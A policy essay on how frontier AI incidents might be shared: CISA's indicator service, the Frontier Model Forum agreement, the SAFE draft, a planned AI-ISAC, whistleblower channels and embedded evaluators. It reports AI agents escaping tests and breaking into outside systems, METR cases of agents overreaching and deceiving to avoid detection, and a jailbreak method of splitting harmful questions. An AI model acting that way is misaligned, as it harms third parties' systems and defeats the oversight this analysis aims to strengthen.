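The best official figures concern a different kind of exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started this free service in 2016 under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 so that companies and public bodies could swap indicators automatically. The Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, its inspector general, reviews AIS every two years. The figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

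| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In the early years, almost all participants received indicators without sharing any. According to DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018.

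The totals also depended on one or two large contributors. The collapse in 2022 came after a federal body that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The Record reported that the inspector general partly blamed the fall in participation on CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

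Even the totals may be unreliable. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) could not confirm the number of indicators in 2019 and 2020 because CISA gave auditors contradictory and incomplete documents.

Participants repeatedly complained about the quality of the indicators. In the 2020 audit, 11 of 17 participants said that the indicators lacked the context needed to act on them, while 5 called the program effective or helpful. An internet address on a list is of little use without an explanation of why it is suspicious or whether the attacker still uses it. In the 2022 audit, participants described false alarms, including warnings about harmless addresses. CISA has since added a score that shows how far it can corroborate an indicator. The participants interviewed for the 2025 audit found the service useful, but only 10 of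 the 135 that auditors approached gave any feedback, and satisfied users may have been more likely to respond.

A government agency runs AIS, unlike an ISAC, and it mixes many sectors, which may explain part of its trouble. CISA officials told the auditors that users minded the difficulty of finding indicators relevant to their sector more than the volume of indicators. An exchange for six AI developers would avoid that problem.

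Federal agencies also held back, so rivalry and fear of government can't fully explain why members withhold information. Some agencies wanted to share only with other agencies. Others did not want to spend staff time preparing material for outsiders, or thought they had nothing unique to offer. A custodian could help by doing more of the preparation itself, for instance by sending an analyst to interview a developer's engineers and write the report.

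### Attackers' traces and developers' own failures

Some AI safety data is much like the indicators that banks exchange. If a developer catches someone using its model to write malicious software, it can share the account details, internet addresses and pattern of requests. Other developers can search their own records for the same traces and close the accounts they find. Reporting the incident doesn't admit fault, because the developer is a victim of misuse, and it reveals little about how the model works. Most new ways of defeating a model's safeguards can be shared on similar terms, although reporting them reveals a weakness in the product.

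False alarms about users would matter more than false alarms about internet addresses. A biologist whose legitimate questions look suspicious could lose access to all six companies' models because one company made a mistake. A developer that reports a user would need to send enough context for the others to judge the case themselves, and each of them should do that before closing an account.

A developer's own failures are harder to share, because a prosecutor or a competitor's sales team could use an account of an agent's escape against the developer. Recipients also need to know how the developer set up the test, what the agent was trying to do and why nobody stopped it sooner, because they cannot simply load the account into a filter. Those details make the report hard to de-identify.

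In the model, with six members and b = 1, sharing a report about an attacker requires a δ of only 0.1 if the sender loses 0.5 by sharing it, while sharing a report about the sender's own failure requires a δ of 0.9 if the sender loses 4.5. These losses are invented, but the second is plausibly several times the first.

One event can produce both kinds of data. When agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the traces they left were ordinary threat indicators for Hugging Face, which had every reason to share them, but for OpenAI they were evidence of its own failure. An exchange could therefore learn about some developers' failures from their victims, if those victims are members. A body limited to frontier developers would exclude most potential victims, so a broader one, such as the AI-ISAC that the Trump administration proposed in 2025, might hear of more cases.

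Any such body should publish separate counts for reports about attackers and reports about members' own failures. If it published only a total, it could pass on thousands of suspicious accounts a year and look successful, even if no developer had ever told it about an escaped agent.

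## The sharing bodies built or proposed for frontier AI

The Frontier Model Forum runs the only such exchange that frontier developers are known to use. A coalition led by Nvidia has drafted a broader one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), and the US government has planned an ISAC for AI since July 2025. Neither appears to have opened.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 and asked it to build secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it started informally, by alerting researchers at other member firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic published and to OpenAI's threat intelligence reports. The members' experts and lawyers then spent about a year working out what the firms could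 share and what legal protection they needed. All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

Only members may submit or receive information. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats, and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including details of who is behind them. The Forum's examples of capabilities of concern are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

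The Forum chose a narrow scope, arguing that this brings together the teams who build defenses, whereas a vague mandate overwhelms them with reports that lack context. The complaints about CISA's automated indicator service support that argument.

If one member finds that splitting a question into harmless-looking parts gets a model to explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium, that member can send the other five the inputs that worked. The five can test their own models on these inputs and train filters to catch them, but may not use them in a sales pitch.

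The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses of shared information: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding flaws in a member's own systems. Model development is probably the hardest to police. Members may use what they receive to generate synthetic training data that closes known safety gaps. This is sensible, but it brings a rival's findings into the training process, where outsiders can't easily check that they improve only safety.

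The Frontier Model Forum has published this list but not the agreement itself. Its page *FMF Information Sharing* links to three updates, and the agreement's text isn't among them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a member that never shares anything risks expulsion, or what happens to one that misuses a report. FS-ISAC, by contrast, publishes its operating rules.

#### Reported results

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test sets for "dual-use" prompts, biology or cybersecurity questions that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across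 member firms".

None of these statements contains a number or describes a specific flaw that a member fixed. The Forum could publish how many of its six members had sent at least one report in each category, which would reveal little about any of them. This matters because in the early years of CISA's service, a few participants supplied everything and the rest only received. The Forum's members may do much better, but the public can judge this only from the Forum's own statements.

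The agreement was 16 months old when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all belonged to the Forum, and all three had agents that got into outsiders' systems. The Forum's three updates predate the companies' disclosures, so they don't show whether any of the companies had warned the others.

#### Sharing information about model copying

The most specific public account of sharing through the Forum is Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026). Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It has many legitimate uses, but the companies believe Chinese competitors are doing it on a large scale in breach of their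 terms of service.

Pooling information could help because each company sees only the requests sent to its own models. A competitor that spreads its requests across three companies might look like an ordinary customer to each.

Two months later, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If the copier releases the model openly, criminals can use those capabilities with no safeguards to stop them. This is a serious safety argument, but the companies would have a strong commercial reason to stop the copying even if it posed no danger. Their cooperation shows that the channel can work against a common adversary, but it is weak evidence that a member would use it to report its own agent's escape.

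This kind of sharing may also carry antitrust risk if competitors jointly identify customers to cut off. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

#### Plans to expand

The Forum intends to try sharing with frontier developers that aren't members and to explore sharing with governments. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

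More members would make sharing more worthwhile for each member. In the earlier model, where sending a report lowers the sender's payoff by 3, plus 0.3 for each rival it helps, six members share only if δ, the weight they put on the next round, is at least 0.9. With ten members the threshold falls to about 0.63, if the newcomers contribute as much as the founders. Chinese developers would be the hardest to include, since three members have been using the Forum to defend themselves against Chinese competitors.

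The Forum's plans for governments are vaguer. It told a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in May 2026 that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting" (Frontier Model Forum). Many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so a government can learn much without the Forum.

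### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

SAFE is a response to the escapes of summer 2026. About a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models and tools for cyber defense. On August 4, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on the alliance's draft, which contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write.

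Participation would be much broader than in the Forum. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the draft invites a range of participants, including AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. The exchange could therefore include both the company that ran an agent and the company whose server the agent had entered.

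However, some of the companies SAFE most needs are missing. OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and Google was also absent at its launch, according to *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Forum. The alliance's origins may put off OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all sell closed models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had created the alliance because "closed AI blocked essential forensics" during the breach, while an open model had helped to contain it (Mboizi (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*).

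#### Reportable events

Members would have to report three kinds of incident, along with certain near misses:

- An AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorization.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized.

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so developers can't avoid reporting by explaining that everyone believed the test environment was simulated. This is a strong rule, because that belief is the most natural excuse when a test agent escapes. The rule on probing is weaker because it depends on the operator's suspicion, and an operator who rarely checks the logs is unlikely to suspect anything.

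Brandon James Allen of the security company Mitiga argues in the company's *SAFE Explained* that SAFE's scope is too narrow, because most AI activity takes place inside an organization's own systems and the failure is sometimes an action the AI didn't take. An agent that wiped its own developer's backups might fall outside SAFE, even though other developers would want to know about it.

#### The reporting clock

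The draft sets a series of deadlines.

| Deadline | What a member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organization |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, within security, legal and investigative limits |
| 90 days | Provide an update on fixes |

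If the reporting deadlines for the Hugging Face breach had run from Monday, July 20, when OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible, OpenAI would have owed SAFE a confidential report by July 24 and the public a preliminary one by August 19. It actually announced its responsibility on July 21 and published its full report on August 26. If the July announcement had counted as the preliminary report, the deadlines would have changed little for the public. The confidential report could have mattered more, because SAFE might have learned from it within days how the agents had got out.

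As with aviation's 10-day limit, a lot depends on when the clock starts. If it had started with the early signals in May, OpenAI would have missed almost every deadline. Starting the clock at the first odd signal would bring warnings sooner, but also many false alarms.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the cause already. SAFE's draft partly avoids this by calling for an initial report, with the fixes reported later.

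#### Evidence and outputs

Members would also have to keep records of an incident, including prompts, the agent's actions, its requests to other software, and the permissions and credentials it held. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that an agent's harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) is like a flight recorder. Keeping these records would make SAFE more useful to engineers than NASA's system, which destroys its original records, but also riskier for the company that supplies them.

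A fixed list of evidence poses a further difficulty. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a newsletter article, argues that the exchange could miss an event that leaves none of the listed records. If so, SAFE would learn most about companies that already keep good logs.

SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across incidents and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation envisages published tests, detection rules, example configurations and guidance on responding to incidents. Anyone could use these, including companies too small to study incidents themselves. Government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers". Companies will care a great deal whether these observers can read individual reports or only the published guidance, because an official who reads a report could start an investigation.

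#### No immunity

SAFE offers no safe harbor to companies that report. Under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", according to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*. This is fair to victims, who shouldn't lose a claim because the company that harmed them filed a report. But a member must keep a detailed file on its own failure and send a report to an outside body, while prosecutors and plaintiffs can still seek both the file and the report.

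Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. The alliance expects members to share information as people in cybersecurity already share threat intelligence. But threat intelligence is mostly about attackers, while SAFE asks members to report their own failures. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which have the most to report, is among those who welcomed the draft.

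Ariel Parnes, Mitiga's co-founder, distinguishes systems meant for learning from systems meant for disclosure, in which companies say as little as they can. He thinks SAFE will work only as a learning system, shaped by engineers instead of lawyers. The draft combines the two by asking for a candid confidential report and then a public one within 30 days. A cautious company would have its lawyers review the confidential report with the public one in mind. SAFE could reduce this problem by publishing its own combined findings from several cases and requiring no public reports from companies beyond those the law requires.

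In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance does not appear to have announced a final version or begun taking reports since then.

### The planned AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). It assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center would help U.S. critical infrastructure sectors exchange intelligence about AI-related security threats. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

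Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to share threat information through the center and brief the government on what they found. Federal agencies could then alert businesses to new phishing methods, autonomous malware, or vulnerabilities in AI models. A water company that would never hear from the Frontier Model Forum might get a warning this way.

Government involvement could also discourage some developers from sharing. President Clinton's 1998 directive left the design of the original center to industry. The AI-ISAC may also become a private body, but officials would set it up and expect briefings from it. A developer worried about giving information to the state would want to see the rules before sending anything.

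#### The case for using existing centers

The information technology industry's center, IT-ISAC, argued in response to the plan that the government did not need a new body. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* says that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing, another such tool, has no ISAC of its own. An existing center can weigh AI threats against the others its members face, and knows how those threats affect its sector. The government already has trusted ways to send sensitive warnings to ISACs, so it can share what it knows about AI today.

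Meserole likewise urged Congress to strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. Both he and IT-ISAC speak for organizations that a new center might compete with, but the argument is sound for ordinary threat intelligence. If criminals use a model to write better fraudulent emails to banks, FS-ISAC can warn the banks, and a second warning from an AI-ISAC would mostly add work.

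The argument is much weaker for information that only frontier developers have. A bank's analysts can describe an attack they have seen, but they don't know that an unreleased model has started finding flaws in banking software, or that an agent has learned to leave its test environment. An AI-ISAC would be worth building if it could get that information from developers and turn it into warnings that hospitals and utilities could use. If it only passed on lists of suspicious internet addresses, it would duplicate the existing centers.

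#### Status

Around February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo on carrying out the plan was going through the agencies concerned, which were considering several options, and that there was no timeline. He said the government wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group". Six months later, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE.

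There is no public sign that the AI-ISAC has opened, and it is now less clear who would build it. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. CISA, the agency with the closest ties to existing ISACs, has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

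On November 12 the task force discussed the related problem of how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Those reports would come from victims, so they could reveal a developer's escaped agent only if the victim noticed the intrusion.

### Where Company A's report would have gone

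In Company A's near miss, an agent escaped from a test and reached a third party's server without causing visible damage. The three bodies would treat a report of this incident very differently.

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE | AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In use | Draft of August 2026 | Plan of July 2025, no known launch |
| Who may submit | Six developers | Developers, deployers, cloud providers, researchers, infrastructure operators and others | Probably AI companies and government agencies |
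| What it covers | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Unauthorized access, breaches of confidential information, persistent probing, certain near misses | AI security threats |
| Who sees it | Member firms | SAFE; affected organizations are told, and the public gets a preliminary report | Probably members and government, with alerts to infrastructure operators |
| Allowed use | Nine safety and security purposes | Learning from failures and improving defenses | Undecided |
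| What comes out | Fixes, guidance and test sets | Tests, detection rules and guidance | Warnings |
| Evidence of results | The Forum's own statements and a news report on model copying | None yet | None yet |
| Company A's near miss | May be reported | Must be reported | Probably outside its main purpose |

The Forum is the only one of the three that could have received the report. If Company A had been a member, it could have described the escape as a sign of model autonomy, which is one of the "capabilities of concern". But the agreement is voluntary, and Company A's lawyers would have had little reason to report the escape. A report would have helped Company B if it had also been a member. The server's owner would probably have heard nothing, because none of the nine permitted uses covers warning an outsider.

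SAFE's draft covers the case much better. The agent entered someone else's system without authorization, so Company A would have had to report it, even though the entry was unintended and did no damage. Company A would also have had to tell the server's owner as soon as possible. These duties would apply only if SAFE opened and Company A chose to join, and a company that wanted to keep the escape quiet would have good reason not to.

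The AI-ISAC, at least as officials have described it, would be a poor fit because there was no outside attacker to warn others about. Company A might still have reported a software flaw that its agent had exploited, without mentioning the escape.

In practice, Company A might have told an outside evaluator instead. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside frontier developers, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Companies had privately reported some of the incidents it studied, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

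METR has also published far more detail than the Forum. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and what it did to avoid detection. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Developers can act on that finding, and METR reached it without publishing everything the companies had told it. But participation was voluntary, and a company could have left out an escape it wanted to hide.

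The engineer who stopped Company A's agent would have had no safe way to report the incident to any of the three bodies. The Forum takes information only from member firms. SAFE invites independent researchers, but an employee who reported her own company's incident would be acting without the company's permission and would have no protection against it.

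## Independent organizations as channels for AI company employees

The engineer who stopped Company A's escaped agent could tell her manager, a regulator or a journalist.

An employee's manager could fix the test setup fastest but may also have a launch date to meet. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from House Democrats that says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The letter, which cites *The New York Times*, says executives defended the pace of testing by pointing to release deadlines.

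A regulator can demand records, but the engineer can't call off an investigation once it starts, and she may not yet know whether what she saw is serious. Talking to a journalist would probably break her confidentiality agreement, and the journalist might publish details that help others repeat the escape. An independent body with technical expertise could tell her whether her worry is well founded before she goes to either.

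### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind asked for an independent organization that could receive employees' concerns, in an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. A few weeks earlier, the press had revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticized the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

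The signatories asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". They also asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff speak openly as long as they protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. In return, they accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first.

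They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The engineer may have this problem too, since Company A may not have broken any law.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, but a hotline does not give employees someone independent to report to. The signatories did not say who should run the organization or what it should do with a report, and two nonprofits have since answered these questions quite differently.

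### Third Opinion

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs a free service for people who aren't sure whether they have anything to report. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the process, which starts with a question that contains no confidential information.

The engineer could ask what a developer should tell the owner of an outside machine if a test agent reaches it and does no visible damage, but she would have to leave out the specific agent, tool and server involved. AIWI advises people to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could work out where it came from.

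She submits it through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address. AIWI recommends using a personal computer and a public network she rarely uses, and running the text through an AI model on her own machine to disguise her writing style. She receives login details and has to keep checking for replies, because AIWI does not store an email address for notifications.

AIWI then helps her refine the question, in an anonymous call if necessary, and looks for experts with no meaningful ties to her employer. It recruits them for each question, and she can suggest names or refuse to show the question to anyone whose identity she doesn't know. Before reading the question, the experts must agree to keep the exchange confidential. They may let the exchange inform their own research but may not say where the idea came from. AIWI passes answers and follow-up questions back and forth, and deletes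 the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

If the answers leave her worried, AIWI can introduce her to lawyers who specialize in whistleblowing and help her find money to pay them. According to AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, the organization can also put the experts in touch with those lawyers where the law allows, so she gets both kinds of advice.

Third Opinion holds so little information, for such a short time, that it is barely a custodian, and this is its main protection. A court could order AIWI to hand over a conversation it had not yet deleted, but the conversation should not contain company secrets. The drawback is that experts answer a general question and can't check what happened. AIWI doesn't promise that it will find an expert or that the answer will be correct, and the process can take weeks, which is too slow if Company B is about to run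 a similar test. AIWI also won't act on a question without the person's consent, so Company B and the server's owner would learn nothing from the exchange.

### Psst.org

Psst.org, a nonprofit co-founded by the writer Amber Scorah, stores workers' documents and accounts of their concerns in an encrypted digital safe. Workers can ask to speak to a lawyer at once, or leave the material there in case someone else deposits a related concern. If the service finds a match, its lawyers can help those workers decide whether to go to a regulator, go to the press or do nothing. In principle, software could compare such deposits without letting anyone read them.

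An employee who learns through matching that a colleague has raised the same concern is less exposed than one who comes forward alone. Several people may also each hold a piece of information that means little until matching brings the pieces together.

It works best for problems that many people have seen. Suppose k people witness something, and each independently deposits an account with probability p. The chance of at least two deposits is

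1 − (1 − p)^k − kp(1 − p)^(k − 1).

If each person who saw the problem has a 20% chance of depositing a report, the chance of a match is about 93% when 20 people saw it. With only five people, it falls to 26%, although there is a 67% chance that at least one of them deposits a report. An escape that a handful of engineers contained within hours is closer to the five-person case. Waiting for a match would often leave a single good report unused, so the option to speak to a lawyer immediately is important.

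Psst.org must keep its material to do its matching, so it holds a more valuable collection than AIWI does. A stolen copy could be very valuable to anyone who decrypted it.

### Whom the law protects an employee for telling

Neither nonprofit is a recipient that the main whistleblower laws name. Those laws protect employees who tell certain people about certain things.

| Law | Whom an employee may tell | Main limit |
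|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate or fix the problem | Covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | The employer's reporting channel and public authorities; the public in some circumstances | Covers breaches of EU law in listed fields |
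| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Government officials and attorneys, in confidence; a court, under seal | Gives immunity from trade-secret liability, not from dismissal |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and responsible people in the company | Congress has not passed it |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against covered staff who make protected disclosures, or from using contracts to prevent those disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

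The engineer is probably covered, because containing agents is her job. But the agent's brief access to one server falls far short of 50 deaths. She would need to argue that the escape revealed a much larger danger or that Company A had violated the act, for instance by misleading the public about its safety practices. Even if she had a strong case, SB 53 would protect her for telling the attorney general but not for telling a charity.

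The EU directive protects some disclosures to the public. An employee may qualify if she first reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Sending a confidential file to a charity is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. However, the directive lets a company appoint an outside organization to run its internal reporting channel. If several developers appointed the same custodian, their European staff could report to it with the same protection as if they had told their employer. The employers would have to agree to this, and they are unlikely to appoint a body they distrust.

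In the United States, the trade-secret immunity is useful but narrow. The disclosure must be made in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It may reach an official "either directly or indirectly", which leaves some room for an intermediary, but an employee would be unwise to assume that the immunity covers disclosure to any charity that might later contact the government.

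The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would address the objection in the Right to Warn letter by protecting reports of a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even where the company had broken no law. It would also prevent employers from using contracts to remove that protection. The signatories also wanted employees to be able to report to independent organizations, but the bill would not add these to the list of recipients.

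#### Going through a lawyer

The engineer can show a lawyer trade secrets under the federal immunity if she is trying to report or investigate a suspected violation. Agents that enter other people's computers may well raise such a suspicion. Her request for legal advice is normally privileged, so Company A can't ordinarily demand it in court. The lawyer can also work out which authority she may approach, remove details the authority doesn't need, and contact it without giving her name at first.

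These protections apply only when the lawyer is acting as a lawyer. A charity doesn't get them just by employing a lawyer, and the engineer could lose the privilege if she sent the same account to a group of outside researchers. Privilege covers what she tells her lawyer but not the underlying events, so a court could still make her testify about the escape. A lawyer can't stop Company A from firing her, but may be able to sue afterward.

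For these reasons, an independent channel should probably put an employee in touch with a lawyer before accepting any confidential material. AIWI's sequence of a harmless question followed by a privileged conversation is sensible.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the company had accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organization.

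OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what each researcher had shared.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI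 fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Wang said instead that she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Koch co-founded AIWI and wrote the article with Scorah of Psst.org and Alex Turner, so two of the three writers have a stake in the argument for outside channels.

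OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Someone hiding a leak would use that setting, but so would many people who care about privacy. The setting also deleted messages that might have shown who was right. Third Opinion's deletion rule has the same drawback. If a company later accused an employee of leaking, she might have no copy of what she had asked.

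Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the public statements. OpenAI has a fair point that a company with valuable secrets can't let each employee decide which outsiders to trust. But the researchers say they were fired even for contact that was part of their work, and they feared that OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged others from speaking freely. Even without knowing who is right, a cautious employee at another company could conclude that talking informally with an evaluator is risky. An agreed recipient, with written rules on what staff may tell it, would have left much less to dispute.

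SB 53 would probably do little to protect the conversations themselves, because METR and Redwood Research are neither public authorities nor part of OpenAI. In an October 29 letter, House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise could cover disclosures to independent organizations without a change in the law.

### Evaluators inside the company

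An employee who can speak to an independent evaluator in her own office may not need to send information outside the company. On September 12, Sam Altman of OpenAI backed "employee-like access" for such evaluators, following a pledge by Anthropic. Later that month, AI companies promised the White House that they would work with outside evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators that Anthropic selects see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October.

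OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research would examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR would look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce would review OpenAI's own tests of model behavior, and Goodfire would study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

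The terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of one agreement:

- The assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing power, equipment and office space.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
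- OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may say whether these affected its conclusions.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings and hears complaints that OpenAI's executives haven't resolved.

Agents have escaped during internal testing, and the ban on publishing results about internal models would keep findings about such near misses from other developers and the public. The board committee would still learn of them.

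#### Rules for talking to staff

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

That rule makes the program nearly useless as a confidential channel, because an engineer who wanted to tell Apollo about an escape would first have to tell the company she wanted to talk.

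Apollo also may not publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let Apollo disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This restriction is easier to defend because it stops evaluators from publishing rumors, and tips would still be useful. An employee could tell Apollo which logs to examine, and Apollo could publish what it found in them without mentioning her, but only if she could first speak to Apollo in private.

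#### Criticism of the access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organizations and the work, but argued that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

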